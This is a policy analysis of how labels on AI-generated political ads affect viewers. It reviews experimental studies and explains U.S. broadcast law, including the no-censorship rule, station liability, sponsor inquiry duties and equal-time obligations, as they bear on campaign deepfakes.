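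Four seconds is also too short for a label on a long ad. In the NRSC's 85-second video, the label would be on screen less than 5% of the time, and anyone who looked up later would miss it. Michigan's requirement that the notice stay readable throughout the ad is better. It works best with a short label, because the FCC's full sentence would cover a wide strip of the picture for the entire ad.

Adding detail to an AI label may not accomplish much. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people judged social media images with basic, moderate and very detailed AI labels. They found the detailed labels more transparent, but the added detail did not change how they engaged with the posts.

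### Spoken and machine-readable labels

A robocall has no screen, so its label has to be spoken. Louisiana's law on cloned voices in campaign calls requires the disclosure at the beginning, and the state's ethics board can fine violators up to $2,500 for a first offense and $5,000 after that, according to the Kansas Press Association. Putting the notice first makes sense because many people hang up before the end. A radio listener may tune in halfway through, so a radio label is safest right next to the cloned voice.

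The FCC asked whether television stations should have to both speak and show the notice, so that people with impaired sight or hearing would get it. Requiring both would help those viewers, but the spoken notice would take up part of the ad's time, as it does on radio. A legislature could require both for deepfakes of real people and only text for everything else.

Colorado and Washington require a second label in the file's metadata, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Metadata is information stored with a file that viewers do not normally see. A station's or platform's software could read this label and flag the ad even if the sponsor made the visible one too small. But the metadata label is lost if someone films the screen and posts the copy, and television viewers never see it, so it is useful as a supplement to the visible label.

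### Labels on misleading images

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared process labels with labels warning that content might mislead. In October 2023, the researchers showed each of 3,223 Americans one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some participants saw no label and others saw one of four. After an unrelated, distracting task, they rated how much they believed the post's claims.

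The "AI-Generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A drop of that size would move a person in the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. A "Manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27, which would move the same person to about the 39th. A label stating that fact-checkers had reviewed the image reduced it by 0.23, which was not clearly different from the AI label's effect.

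In December, the researchers tested combinations on 4,356 other people. A label saying the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The two warnings did not reinforce each other, but the longer label was still among the most effective. If these results apply to ads, they support wording like Michigan's, which covers both how the content was made and whether it is true.

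People who saw the plain "AI-Generated" label were about as willing to share, like or comment on the post as people who saw no label. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI made people less willing to share or like the post, but the effects were generally smaller in the second experiment. Participants may share a fake because it amuses them or supports their side, and a deepfake could keep circulating online with an AI label attached.

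Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had not noticed it at first. The label's effects might be weaker in a real feed, where each post competes with many others, or stronger with a larger label.

### Labels on accurate content

A process label can also reduce belief in true claims. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated labeled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false."

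To find out why, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they explained the term "AI-generated" to some participants. According to The Decoder, people were skeptical when they got no explanation or when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not when they read that AI had only improved the style. So people who see the label without an explanation seem to assume that AI did everything.

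Labels on images may cause a similar problem to labels on headlines. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels made the AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true. Another experiment, described by The Debrief, found that an AI label made accurate information less credible and misinformation more credible. The misinformation result conflicts with the findings of Wittenberg and colleagues, so it is a weak basis for a rule. The studies agree much more closely that labels make true claims less believable.

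The FCC's proposal noted that campaigns can use AI to translate a candidate's message into several languages in the candidate's own voice. A Spanish-speaking voter who saw the FCC's proposed label on such an ad might doubt it, even if it accurately described the candidate's position. Wording such as "AI translated this speech" would be better because viewers would be less likely to imagine that AI did more than translate.

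### Tests on political ads

Brennen's team tested labels on ads rather than posts. About 1,000 people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Each saw two ads for invented candidates in county commission races, with Michigan's label, Florida's label or no label. Some candidates appeared to be Republicans, some Democrats, and some had no clear party. Participants then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the accuracy of the ads.

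The labels hurt the candidates who used AI. Participants rated the attacker and the target about equally when an attack ad had no label. Adding a label lowered ratings of the attacker but did not change ratings of the target. Brennen told Marketplace that his team had not predicted this. He said the effects of the labels were "pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed them.

If this result holds for real races, a label on Paxton's ad would reduce his support somewhat without repairing any damage to Talarico. Labels might deter campaigns from making deepfakes, but they would do little to help the victims. The deterrent is weaker when an outside group makes the ad, since Dowling and Wichowsky's experiments suggest that voters often don't connect a group's attack with the candidate it helps.

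Participants gave lower ratings to candidates from their own party and candidates without a party, but not to candidates from the other party. Brennen thinks they already rated the other party's candidates so low that those ratings had little room to fall. He pointed out that ads matter most for turnout and fundraising, which depend on a candidate's own supporters, so even a small loss among them could worry a campaign.

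The consultants' foundation used a mock mayoral ad in which a candidate promoted himself and criticized his opponent. One version had no AI content, and the other used the same script but with the candidate's voice and facial expressions generated by AI. Different groups watched each version with and without the label and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Approval dropped sharply when the label appeared, even in the version without AI, while attention to the ad rose. Large type reduced trust, but many viewers missed the label in small type, according to Campaigns & Elections. Viewers who knew less about technology reacted more strongly.

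The foundation belongs to an industry that would rather not label its ads, so its emphasis on the penalty deserves some caution. But its finding about type size agrees with Brennen's. A label must be large enough for people to notice, and once they notice it, they will judge even a harmless ad more harshly. This is a good reason to reserve conspicuous labels for deepfakes and to record harmless uses of AI in the political file.

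### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

A viewer can read a label, believe it, and still be influenced by the video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with a 60-second clip of an invented local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Before it played, some participants read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

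In the first experiment, with 175 people, 53% of those who read the warning judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 12% of the control group. In the second, with 275 people, 86% relied on the deepfake without a warning and 47% with one. The third, with 223 people, used a different deepfake, of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and the warning reduced the share who relied on it from 88% to 56%. About half of the people who accepted that they had watched a deepfake still relied on it.

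The warning therefore helped a good deal, but it did not make people ignore what they had seen. Participants had little other information, and Carter was fictional, so some may have treated the video as part of the story. Voters have other sources of information about a real Senate candidate. But these participants also saw a plain warning before the video, which is far more than most ads provide.

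Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, with two samples of 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then saw a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. The warning added that the content was "likely to be false", so it was partly a truth label. It reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who read it still thought him guiltier than did people who never saw the video. Even when a narrator also revealed that the witness had fraud convictions, the two measures together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

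Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves viewers without an explanation of what happened. If the politician was not driving, viewers still want to know who was, and the fake offers an answer. A correction that states what really happened might work better than one that only denies the false version, though their experiments did not test this. A campaign can provide that kind of correction more easily than a label can.

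PsyPost describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even though viewers found the videos much less believable than genuine ones. Some participants read advice beforehand on spotting fabricated news, and others read a point-by-point fact-check afterward. The damage to reputations supports Cailin O'Connor's view that a fake can hurt someone without fooling anyone, and it is a problem for any rule that relies on labels alone.

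Labels seem to have even less effect on arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label attributing it to an AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that the messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and that the labels made no difference, although most participants believed them. An argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, but a recording's value as evidence depends on its being real. This is another reason to require labels on fake recordings but not on AI-written scripts.

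### Content without a label

Viewers who get used to labels may assume that anything without one is real, as Carr warned when he opposed the FCC's proposal.

The best direct test is in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six contained images that AI had made or altered, and six contained real news photographs. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the events had really happened.

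Both labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labeled images, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. Unlabeled images seemed more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as large a change. This gain was clear for real photographs, but for unlabeled AI images it was about half as large and too small to distinguish from chance.

By early September 2026, about seven in ten of the AI ads on the Wesleyan list carried no label. If the German results applied to those ads, and each unlabeled fake gained as much trust as the average unlabeled image, that gain would cancel roughly half of the benefit from labeling the other three in ten. The real loss is probably smaller, because many of the unlabeled ads would fool nobody. Partial labeling still looks better than none, and the increased trust in real photographs is welcome if politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

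Other evidence is mixed. Altay and Gilardi labeled only half of the AI headlines shown to one group, and Wittenberg and colleagues cite their study as evidence against the effect. Warnings can also make people doubt real content. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, a general reminder that deepfakes exist made participants less sure of Carter's guilt, even if they had watched the real video. A false warning on the real video did more damage, reducing the share who relied on it from 90% to 66%. Drafters should avoid general warnings, such as a station's announcement that some political ads may contain AI.

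### Testing a label before adopting it

Only Brennen's team and the consultants' foundation tested labels on campaign ads, and both used fictional local candidates. The other experiments used posts, headlines, written arguments or staged confessions. People can study a post for as long as they like, but a television ad lasts 30 seconds and they may see it dozens of times. The German participants were 31 years old on average, much younger than the typical audience for broadcast news. None of the studies measured votes. They are fairly good evidence about which words make people doubt an image, but weak evidence about how a label would affect a Senate race.

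A state could fill much of this gap cheaply before it fixes its wording. It could test a fabricated attack ad and an accurate ad that AI has translated into another language, each with no label, a process label or a truth label. Participants should watch at broadcast speed, with the sponsor line and approval in place, and then see a genuine ad without a label. They would say whether they noticed the label, whether they think the person really spoke those words, what they think of both candidates, and whether they trust the genuine ad.

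The sample would have to be larger than Brennen's. The 2023 experiment found a gap of 0.13 standard deviations between the "Manipulated" and "AI-Generated" labels. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that size requires about 930 people for each version, or about 5,600 for six versions. Pawelczyk and colleagues spent about £2,100 to recruit roughly 900 people for a ten-minute survey, so at their rates the whole test would cost around £13,000.

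Results from label tests will go out of date. Most Americans had little experience of generative AI when Wittenberg and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, and a label that alarmed viewers then may bore them by 2028. A legislature should therefore put the definition and the duty to label in the statute, and let the election agency set the label's exact wording and type size by regulation, so the agency can change them after each test.

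## Deciding whether the station or the sponsor is responsible

A legislature that requires a label on AI-generated campaign ads must also decide who is responsible when the label is missing. The sponsor knows whether AI made the ad, but the station is easier to find and can stop the ad the same day. Federal law already divides responsibility according to who bought the time, and it overrides any state rule that would punish a station for airing an ad it had no right to refuse.

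### Farmers Union v. WDAY

Section 315 of the Communications Act gives a station "no power of censorship" over what candidates broadcast. Congress took the ban from the Radio Act without saying whether a station could still remove libel. Nebraska's highest court thought it could, but most later courts disagreed, and the FCC did too from 1948.

The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in Farmers Union v. WDAY (1959). In 1956 A. C. Townley, a candidate for the Senate in North Dakota, went on WDAY to answer speeches by two rivals. He accused them of conspiring with the Farmers Union to set up a "Communist Farmers Union Soviet" in the state. WDAY aired the speech uncut because it believed section 315 required it to. The Farmers Union sued both Townley and the station for libel.

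Justice Hugo Black first held that a station may not delete libel from a candidate's speech. He wrote that it is rarely clear whether a statement is defamatory, and that a station would have to decide in the middle of a campaign. A nervous station would cut anything faintly objectionable, and a biased one could silence a candidate on the pretext of removing libel. No court could correct the mistake before the election.

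Black then held that the station was immune, because otherwise a state could punish it for "the very conduct the statute demands". The Farmers Union replied that stations could buy insurance or turn away all candidates. Black answered that stations would have to absorb the cost of the insurance, since they could not charge candidates extra, and that turning everyone away would take political debate off the air. Stations can no longer turn away all candidates in federal races, because Congress has since given federal candidates a right to buy time.

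All nine justices agreed that WDAY could not have cut the speech, but four thought North Dakota could still hold it liable. Justice Felix Frankfurter pointed out that the Senate had written an immunity into the 1927 bill, that a conference committee had taken it out, and that Congress had rejected later attempts to add one. Black gave more weight to Congress's refusal to let stations censor, and noted that Congress had amended section 315 without disturbing the FCC's view that stations were immune.

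Black's reasoning fits deepfakes only in part. A station can find out whether Talarico ever read his tweets to a camera much more easily than it can judge whether a speech is libelous, and one phone call to his campaign would probably be enough. But most state laws also require a judgment about whether a reasonable viewer would be fooled, and some require one about whether the ad is satire. A biased or frightened station could get those judgments wrong, and the courts still could not repair the damage in time.

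### The limits of the no-censorship rule

The rule protects a "use", which requires the candidate's own voice or picture to be identifiable in the ad. According to Lerman Senter, a "fleeting" appearance may not count. If the ad qualifies, the rule covers everything in it, including a synthetic depiction of a rival. A federal candidate's spoken approval normally meets the requirement, but federal law doesn't require candidates for governor to give one. If a candidate for governor buys an ad containing only a deepfake of an opponent and a sponsor line, the station can probably refuse it.

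According to Broadcast Law Blog, a station may reject a use only in extreme circumstances, such as when the ad would violate federal criminal law or, possibly, when it contains a false emergency alert. Violating a state deepfake law, even a criminal one, is not one of those circumstances.

Stations have tried milder measures than refusing an ad. In 1992 Daniel Becker, a Georgia Republican running for the U.S. House, wanted to air a 30-minute anti-abortion commercial but could not get the time he asked for, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Two years later the FCC ruled that stations could move ads with graphic images of aborted fetuses to hours when fewer children were watching. The federal appeals court in Washington unanimously overturned that order in Becker v. FCC (1996). The court said that sending a candidate's ad to a "broadcasting Siberia" after midnight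 was a kind of censorship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Limits TV Control of Political Ads* (1996).

WMUR-TV, a New Hampshire station, relied on the overturned order in a dispute over similar ads. The FCC (1996) rejected its argument and added that the order had only allowed stations to move the ads to other times, not to refuse them. A station that dislikes a candidate's deepfake therefore can neither refuse it nor move it to a time when few people are watching.

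A station that must carry a candidate's ad can still comment on it. Lerman Senter advises that the station may air a notice just before the ad telling viewers that federal law requires it to carry the ad, as long as it airs the same notice before the ads of every candidate for that office. The station may also warn parents about an unsuitable ad without adding a warning to the other candidates' ads, and it may report on the controversy in its news programs.

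The no-censorship rule and the immunity cover broadcast stations and local cable companies. Neither covers cable networks, online services, or ads that run only on a station's website. So a station that airs Paxton's ad during its evening news could be immune from a libel suit over the broadcast but still be sued for running the same ad on its web page. Section 230 may protect some online publishers.

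### Third-party ads and takedown letters

A station chooses whether to air a PAC's ad, so it is legally responsible for the ad much as it would be for a furniture commercial. But a candidate is a public figure, and to win a libel suit must show that the station knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. Station staff who have never heard of the disputed vote or business deal don't know that the ad is wrong, so the station can air some false claims without being liable.

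The candidate's lawyers therefore write to the station. A typical letter identifies the ad, explains why a claim is false, attaches documents and demands that the station stop airing the ad. If the station keeps running it, the letter becomes evidence of what the station knew. Lerman Senter reports that stations get these challenges more often as outside groups buy more ads.

The firm tells stations to ask the buyer to substantiate its claims and to ask whoever wants the ad withdrawn to explain the objection in detail. A station that concludes in good faith that the ad is reasonably substantiated can keep running it, though it may need to suspend the ad while waiting for documents.

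Stations mostly have an incentive to pull the ad. A letter costs a campaign very little, while even a weak libel suit is expensive to defend. But pulling the ad also means losing revenue. At Portland's rate for issue groups, almost $945 a spot, a station that dropped 100 spots would lose about $94,500. FIRE (2024) predicted that political opponents would manipulate the complaint process under the FCC's AI rule, and campaigns already have good reason to exaggerate in letters about ordinary ads.

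A deepfake strengthens the letter because the depicted candidate can state flatly that he never said the words on camera, and the buyer has no genuine recording to offer in reply. It also weakens the letter because libel law punishes damaging falsehoods, not forgery itself. In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a speaker's words does not prove knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters their meaning. The NRSC could cite that case to defend its use of the tweets, which Talarico wrote. The case would help less with the remarks it invented, though a jury might doubt that "So true" harms anyone's reputation. A state that wants stations to refuse this kind of ad therefore cannot rely on libel law.

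### One deepfake, several buyers

Suppose an ad contains a deepfake of a Senate candidate confessing to a bribe he never took. Whether the station is responsible depends on who buys the ad and where it runs.

| Buyer and outlet | May the outlet refuse the ad over its content? | May the victim sue the outlet for libel? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival Senate candidate who appears in the ad, on a broadcast station | No | No |
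| The same candidate, on a local cable system | No | No |
| The same candidate, on a national cable network | Yes | Yes |
| The same candidate, on a station's website only | Yes | Yes, unless another law such as Section 230 applies |
| PAC, on a broadcast station | Yes | Yes |

The victim may always sue the buyer, because the immunity protects only the station. The Farmers Union, for example, sued Townley as well as WDAY.

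A viewer in Houston could see the rival's version and the PAC's version in the same commercial break and notice no difference except the sponsor line, yet the station could have pulled only the PAC's. This distinction keeps station managers from deciding which candidates' ads are honest, even though it looks arbitrary. The candidate also has to face voters under his own name, while a PAC can close after the election.

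The different rules for candidate and PAC ads allow some evasion, because a PAC whose deepfake is rejected can give the script to the candidate, who can then insist that the station run it. However, the candidate must appear in the ad and, in a federal race, approve it.

### State labels on candidate ads

The law is unsettled on whether a station may add a state's AI label to a candidate's ad. Stations may already insert a missing sponsor line over a candidate's objection, but a federal statute requires that line.

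Public Citizen told the FCC that an AI label is compatible with the no-censorship rule and asked for a formal ruling saying so. It complained that the no-censorship rule was currently "working to preempt" action by the states. Black's opinion offers some support for Public Citizen's position, because it describes censorship as examining expression in order to prevent the publication of objectionable material, and a label does not prevent publication. FIRE disagreed in its own comments, arguing that a label rule puts stations in an unfair dilemma because they must run political ads unaltered.

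Becker makes Public Citizen's argument harder to make. The FCC's 1994 order did not prevent publication either, and the court still found censorship because stations were treating some ads worse based on their content. A station that decides for itself that an ad is deceptive and adds a warning is making the same kind of decision. The risk is lower if the candidate has told the station in writing that the ad contains a deepfake, because the station is then passing on the sponsor's own statement. It is lower still if the label runs just before the ad and does not alter the candidate's pictures. Until the FCC or a court rules, a cautious station would ask the candidate to add the label and, if he declined, air the ad as delivered.

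States face a second obstacle. The Fifth Circuit's *KVUE, Inc. v. Margaret Moore* (1983) is the closest precedent on state rules for broadcast political ads. Texas made it a crime to charge any political advertiser more than a station's lowest rate, at any time of year. It also required political ads to carry a label such as "political advertising" and the name and address of the sponsor or its agent. KVUE, an Austin television station, sued the county attorney after losing about $4,400 in two years by obeying the price rule.

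The court struck down the price rule. Congress had limited the discount to candidates and to the weeks before an election, partly to encourage shorter and cheaper campaigns. Texas had extended it to issue groups and to the whole year, which encouraged longer and more expensive ones. The court also thought stations might respond by refusing to sell time to state candidates at all.

The court upheld the Texas sponsor notice, but only for state races. A station could easily comply with both the Texas notice and the federal one, and the extra words helped viewers in the way Congress intended. For federal races, the court relied on a 1978 joint statement by the FCC and the FEC declaring that federal notice rules displace any state law imposing "additional notices on political advertising by Federal candidates or committees". It therefore invalidated the Texas notice for those sponsors, even though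 the notice did not contradict the federal one.

By the same reasoning, Texas or Louisiana, both in the Fifth Circuit, could require an AI label on a broadcast ad in a governor's race, but not on Paxton's ad and probably not on the NRSC's. Minnesota and Michigan are in other circuits, whose courts need not follow KVUE. A state could argue that the 1978 statement concerned notices about who paid for an ad, not how the pictures were made, and that judges now give less weight to agencies' views of the law than they did in 1983.

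The court in KVUE also rejected the station's First Amendment claim, reasoning that the extra words were a very small burden. The Supreme Court affirmed in 1984, but as the Texas Attorney General has noted, that was before McIntyre, the 1995 case that protected anonymous campaign leaflets. An AI label of 14 or 17 words is also a heavier burden than an address.

### How much a station must ask

The FCC's 2024 proposal would have required stations to ask buyers of political ads whether the ads contained AI-generated content. Two rulings about foreign governments that lease airtime are the best guide to how far such a duty can go.

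In 2021 the FCC required stations to take five steps before leasing airtime. They had to tell the buyer about the disclosure rule, ask whether the buyer was a foreign government or its agent, and ask the same about anyone further back in the chain of production. They then had to check the buyer's name against two federal sources and keep a record of these steps. Broadcasters challenged only the requirement to check the federal sources.

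In *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), Judge Walker agreed with the broadcasters. Section 317 tells a station to use "reasonable diligence to obtain" information "from its employees" and from the people it deals with directly. Walker concluded that a station must be diligent in asking those people, but has no duty to look anywhere else or to guarantee that their answers are true. He called this "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation". He also concluded that the FCC could not use its general power to write rules to require more, because Congress had already chosen the method. A critic writing in Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, called the reading inflexible and thought the court was unfamiliar with the statute's history.

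The FCC tried again in *Sponsorship Identification Requirements for Foreign Government-Provided Programming* (2024), which gives stations a choice of two methods. A station can fill in a one-page certification and ask the buyer to do the same, or it can ask the buyer to search for its own name on the federal websites and send a screenshot. If the buyer never answers, the station may still air the program, but it must be able to show that it asked.

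The broadcasters sued again and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that stations must "ask the right questions, not require the right answers". The court thought the paperwork modest and upheld both methods.

The burden of the FCC's AI inquiry would easily pass this test, because the inquiry let stations rely on the buyer's answer. After the 2025 ruling, the FCC could probably also have stations ask for a signed form. It might copy the screenshot method by having them ask the buyer for the original footage behind a disputed scene.

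The harder question is whether the FCC has the authority to make stations ask about AI. Section 317 requires a station to ask for the information it needs to announce who paid for an ad. Whether the ad shows a synthetic face has nothing to do with who paid, so the FCC could not have based its AI question on section 317 and had to rely mainly on its general public interest power. The foreign-sponsor rulings are therefore good evidence that a duty to ask is reasonable, but weak evidence that the FCC may impose this one. Congress or a state could impose a similar duty without that problem, though KVUE would still be an obstacle for a state in federal races.

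Three details of the foreign-sponsor rule matter for anyone who copies it:

- **The chain of production.** The person who books the airtime often did not make the ad and may honestly not know how someone else did. The foreign-sponsor rule has stations ask about people further back, but the 2025 court dismissed the challenge to that question as too late, so nobody knows whether it is lawful. An AI rule should also require the ad's producer to inform the buyer.
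- **How often to ask.** A station can question a regular lessee once a year if the program stays the same. That would not work for campaigns, which deliver new ads every few days. The station would need an answer for each ad.
- **Who is exempt.** The FCC left candidate ads out of the foreign-sponsor rule, because other laws already require candidates to identify themselves and bar foreign donations. No federal law makes candidates disclose a deepfake, so an AI rule has no similar reason to exempt them.

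### What state laws ask of stations

State deepfake laws differ in how they treat stations. Pillsbury reviewed the early ones around the start of 2024. Michigan's penalties for unlabeled AI ads did not apply to stations paid to run them. Texas punishes a person who both creates a deepfake and causes its publication, so a station that only airs one appears not to be liable. Washington exempted stations that federal law bars from censoring a candidate's ad. Pillsbury found no protection for broadcasters in Minnesota's 2023 law, but that law now exempts a station when federal law requires it to carry a candidate's deepfake.

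Minnesota's exemption mostly restates WDAY, since a state already could not punish a station for airing a candidate's use. Such exemptions still help station managers, who can read the statute without knowing the case. States do have a choice about PAC ads. Under a blanket exemption like Michigan's, only libel law gives a station a legal reason to refuse an outside group's deepfake. A blanket exemption can also make the law vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, since the treatment of broadcasters was an issue in the ruling against Hawaii's law.

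Several bills in Pillsbury's review took a middle course. New Hampshire's and South Carolina's would have covered anyone who "knew or should have known" that an item was a deepfake, but exempted a station that was paid to air the item and had made a good-faith effort to establish that it was not. Maryland's 2026 law has a similar exemption. But "good faith" is vague, and a station could reasonably wonder whether asking the buyer is enough or whether it has to hire an expert.

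Legislators could define it with the two standards broadcasters already know. A station would be protected if it had asked the buyer in writing and kept the answer. For a third-party ad, the protection would end if the person depicted sent a sworn statement that identified the ad by title and date and said the scene never took place. The station would then have to ask the buyer for proof and, if none arrived within a business day or two, stop the ad or add the label. The sworn statement would discourage some of the false complaints that FIRE feared, since a candidate who lied in one would risk prosecution for perjury.

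Without a definition like this, a takedown letter can create liability under state law as well as libel law. New York's rule depends on actual knowledge that an item is deceptive, and a station with the original recording in its inbox will find it hard to deny that knowledge. The letters also have to follow different rules in each state, and Broadcast Law Blog reports that in a few states the civil and criminal statutes have inconsistent disclosure requirements.

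### Certifications from advertisers

In *Special Report*, Skall (2026), a lawyer for broadcasters, recommends that every station using AI adopt a written policy on disclosure, consent and compensation, and collect certifications about AI from its advertisers and programmers. He thinks new laws in California and elsewhere have made this more urgent.

Stations can raise the issue of deepfakes in paperwork they already use. The disclosure statement they give candidates must already mention that candidates have to comply with federal, state and local disclosure laws, and it could also name the state's AI law. Stations could ask whether an ad contains a deepfake on the National Association of Broadcasters' standard forms, which most political buyers fill in.

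A station has more leverage over a PAC than over a candidate. If a PAC refuses to sign a certification, the station has a good reason to reject its ad. The station can also ask the PAC to promise to cover its legal costs if someone sues. According to Lerman Senter, it cannot demand that promise from a candidate because it has no liability for the candidate's ad. It also cannot turn away a candidate who leaves the deepfake question blank, though it can put the incomplete form in its political file.

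## Giving candidates access and a chance to reply

The equal opportunities rule, often called equal time, is part of section 315 of the Communications Act. It requires a station that must air a candidate's deepfake to also sell time to the rival shown in the ad. The rule offers a possible remedy for synthetic media, because the rival can reply and nobody has to take the ad down.

### How a rival claims time

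The rule applies when a station airs a "use," meaning an appearance by a candidate in voice or picture. The law firm Covington notes that a cameo or comedy bit can be a use, just as a speech can. The FCC doesn't count a hostile picture of a candidate in an opponent's ad.

The station has no duty to notify the other candidates. If it gave the time away, it must put a record in its political file as soon as possible, and rivals can check the file. A rival has seven days from the first appearance to ask for time, and a third candidate cannot restart that period by waiting for the rival's reply.

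The station must then offer rivals comparable time. The FCC (2026) explains that this means a similar length and a similar potential audience, so a station cannot offer a 4 a.m. slot in response to an evening appearance. The price must match too, so if the first candidate got free time, a rival does as well.

### Two candidates and fifteen

If Jane Smith buys twenty 30-second spots in a station's evening news at $300 each, her only opponent, Tom Lee, may buy twenty comparable spots for the same $6,000. If he has only $1,500, he can buy five. The rule prevents the station from favoring Smith, but it doesn't offset her larger budget.

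Suppose the station gives Smith ten free minutes on a cooking show. Lee also gets ten free minutes, and the station cannot require him to follow the show's format. The no-censorship rule lets him fill the time with anything he likes, including a synthetic video of Smith.

| What the station gave Smith | It must offer one rival | It must offer fourteen rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty paid spots | Twenty spots for $6,000 | 280 spots for $84,000 |
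| Ten free minutes | Ten free minutes | Two hours and twenty minutes, free |

If a station gives one of fifteen candidates a free ten-minute segment, the other fourteen can each claim ten minutes, though most of them may have almost no support. The station can avoid this by keeping every candidate off its entertainment programs. In a state or local race, it can also refuse to sell ads to any of them.

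Some stations have kept candidates off the air to avoid owing their opponents free time. In the 1980s a Sacramento television station calculated that it would owe 33 hours if its reporter William Branch kept appearing on the news while he ran for a small town's council. It told him to take unpaid leave during the campaign. When Arnold Schwarzenegger ran in California's 2003 recall election against more than 130 others, stations did not air his films.

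The rule works more smoothly when few candidates are running. Kamala Harris appeared on *Saturday Night Live* three days before the 2024 election, and NBC gave Donald Trump free time the next day during its coverage of a NASCAR race.

### The Lar Daly ruling

In 1959 Lar Daly, a perennial candidate running for mayor of Chicago, asked local stations for airtime because their newscasts had shown the incumbent, Richard J. Daley, carrying out official duties such as greeting the president of Argentina. The FCC ruled in Daly's favor by one vote. It counted even a few seconds of news film as a "use" of the station, so a station that covered the mayor at work might owe time to everyone running against him.

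Within months, Congress amended section 315 to exempt newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental, and on-the-spot coverage of news events. Each exemption applies only to "bona fide" news. Congress left the FCC to decide which programs qualified, and broadcasters and regulators have argued over the phrase ever since.

### Debates

The 1959 amendment did not mention debates between candidates. Congress suspended the rule for presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the 1960 race, so the networks could broadcast four debates between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon without giving time to minor-party candidates. The suspension then expired.

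In 1962 the FCC ruled that debates were not exempt from the equal-time rule. There were no general election presidential debates in 1964, 1968 or 1972, partly because of this ruling and partly because front-runners had little wish to share a stage. In 1975 the FCC reversed itself and decided that a debate was an exempt news event if someone other than the broadcaster organized it and stations covered it live. The League of Women Voters organized the 1976 debates on that basis. Since 1983 broadcasters have been able to organize debates themselves without losing the exemption.

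Excluded candidates have had little success under section 315. Ralph Forbes, an independent candidate for Congress in Arkansas, made a First Amendment claim instead after a state-owned public station left him out of a 1992 debate. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1998 because the station had excluded him for lack of public support, not for his opinions.

### Reasonable access

The equal opportunities rule does not help a candidate if a station refuses airtime to all candidates. Congress addressed this for federal candidates by giving them a right of reasonable access.

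CBS v. FCC (1981) settled how strong the right of access is. In October 1979 Jimmy Carter's campaign asked the three networks for 30 minutes of prime time in early December, to show a film about his presidency after he announced his run for reelection. CBS offered two five-minute slots, one of them in the daytime. NBC refused because it thought it was too early in the political season, and ABC had not decided when it would start selling political time. The FCC found that all three had violated the law.

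The Supreme Court agreed, 6 to 3. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that once a campaign has begun, a broadcaster must consider each federal candidate's request individually and cannot apply a blanket policy. It may weigh how much time it has already sold the candidate, how badly the request would disrupt its schedule, and how many rivals are likely to ask for the same. To refuse a request, it has to give a reason connected to those facts. Justice Byron White, who had written Red Lion, dissented because he thought the FCC was substituting its own judgment for the broadcasters'.

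Reasonable access makes synthetic media harder for a station to handle because the station cannot avoid a Senate candidate's deepfakes by refusing all political ads. It also cannot ban 30-second ads from federal candidates on the ground that short ads are more deceptive. In a race for governor, a station can refuse all political ads or ban 30-second ones, provided it treats the candidates alike.

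### The fairness doctrine

From 1949 the FCC's fairness doctrine also required stations to cover controversial public issues and to present contrasting views on them. It applied to issues, while the equal opportunities rule applies to candidates. The fairness doctrine did not require equal time or entitle any particular person to appear, so the station chose who would speak for the other side.

Two related rules, which the FCC codified in 1967, specified who got time to reply. Under the personal attack rule, a station that broadcast an attack on someone's honesty or character during a discussion of a public issue had a week to notify the person, supply a tape or summary, and offer time to reply. The rule did not cover attacks by candidates and their campaign associates on one another. Under the political editorial rule, a station that endorsed a candidate had 24 hours to notify the opponents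 and offer them time. The Supreme Court upheld both rules in Red Lion.

In 1970, the FCC added a rule that if a station sold time to one candidate's supporters, the rival's supporters could buy comparable time. Lawyers call this the Zapple doctrine, after the Senate staff member who asked the FCC about it. It comes closest to a right to reply to PAC ads, although the rival's supporters had to pay for their time.

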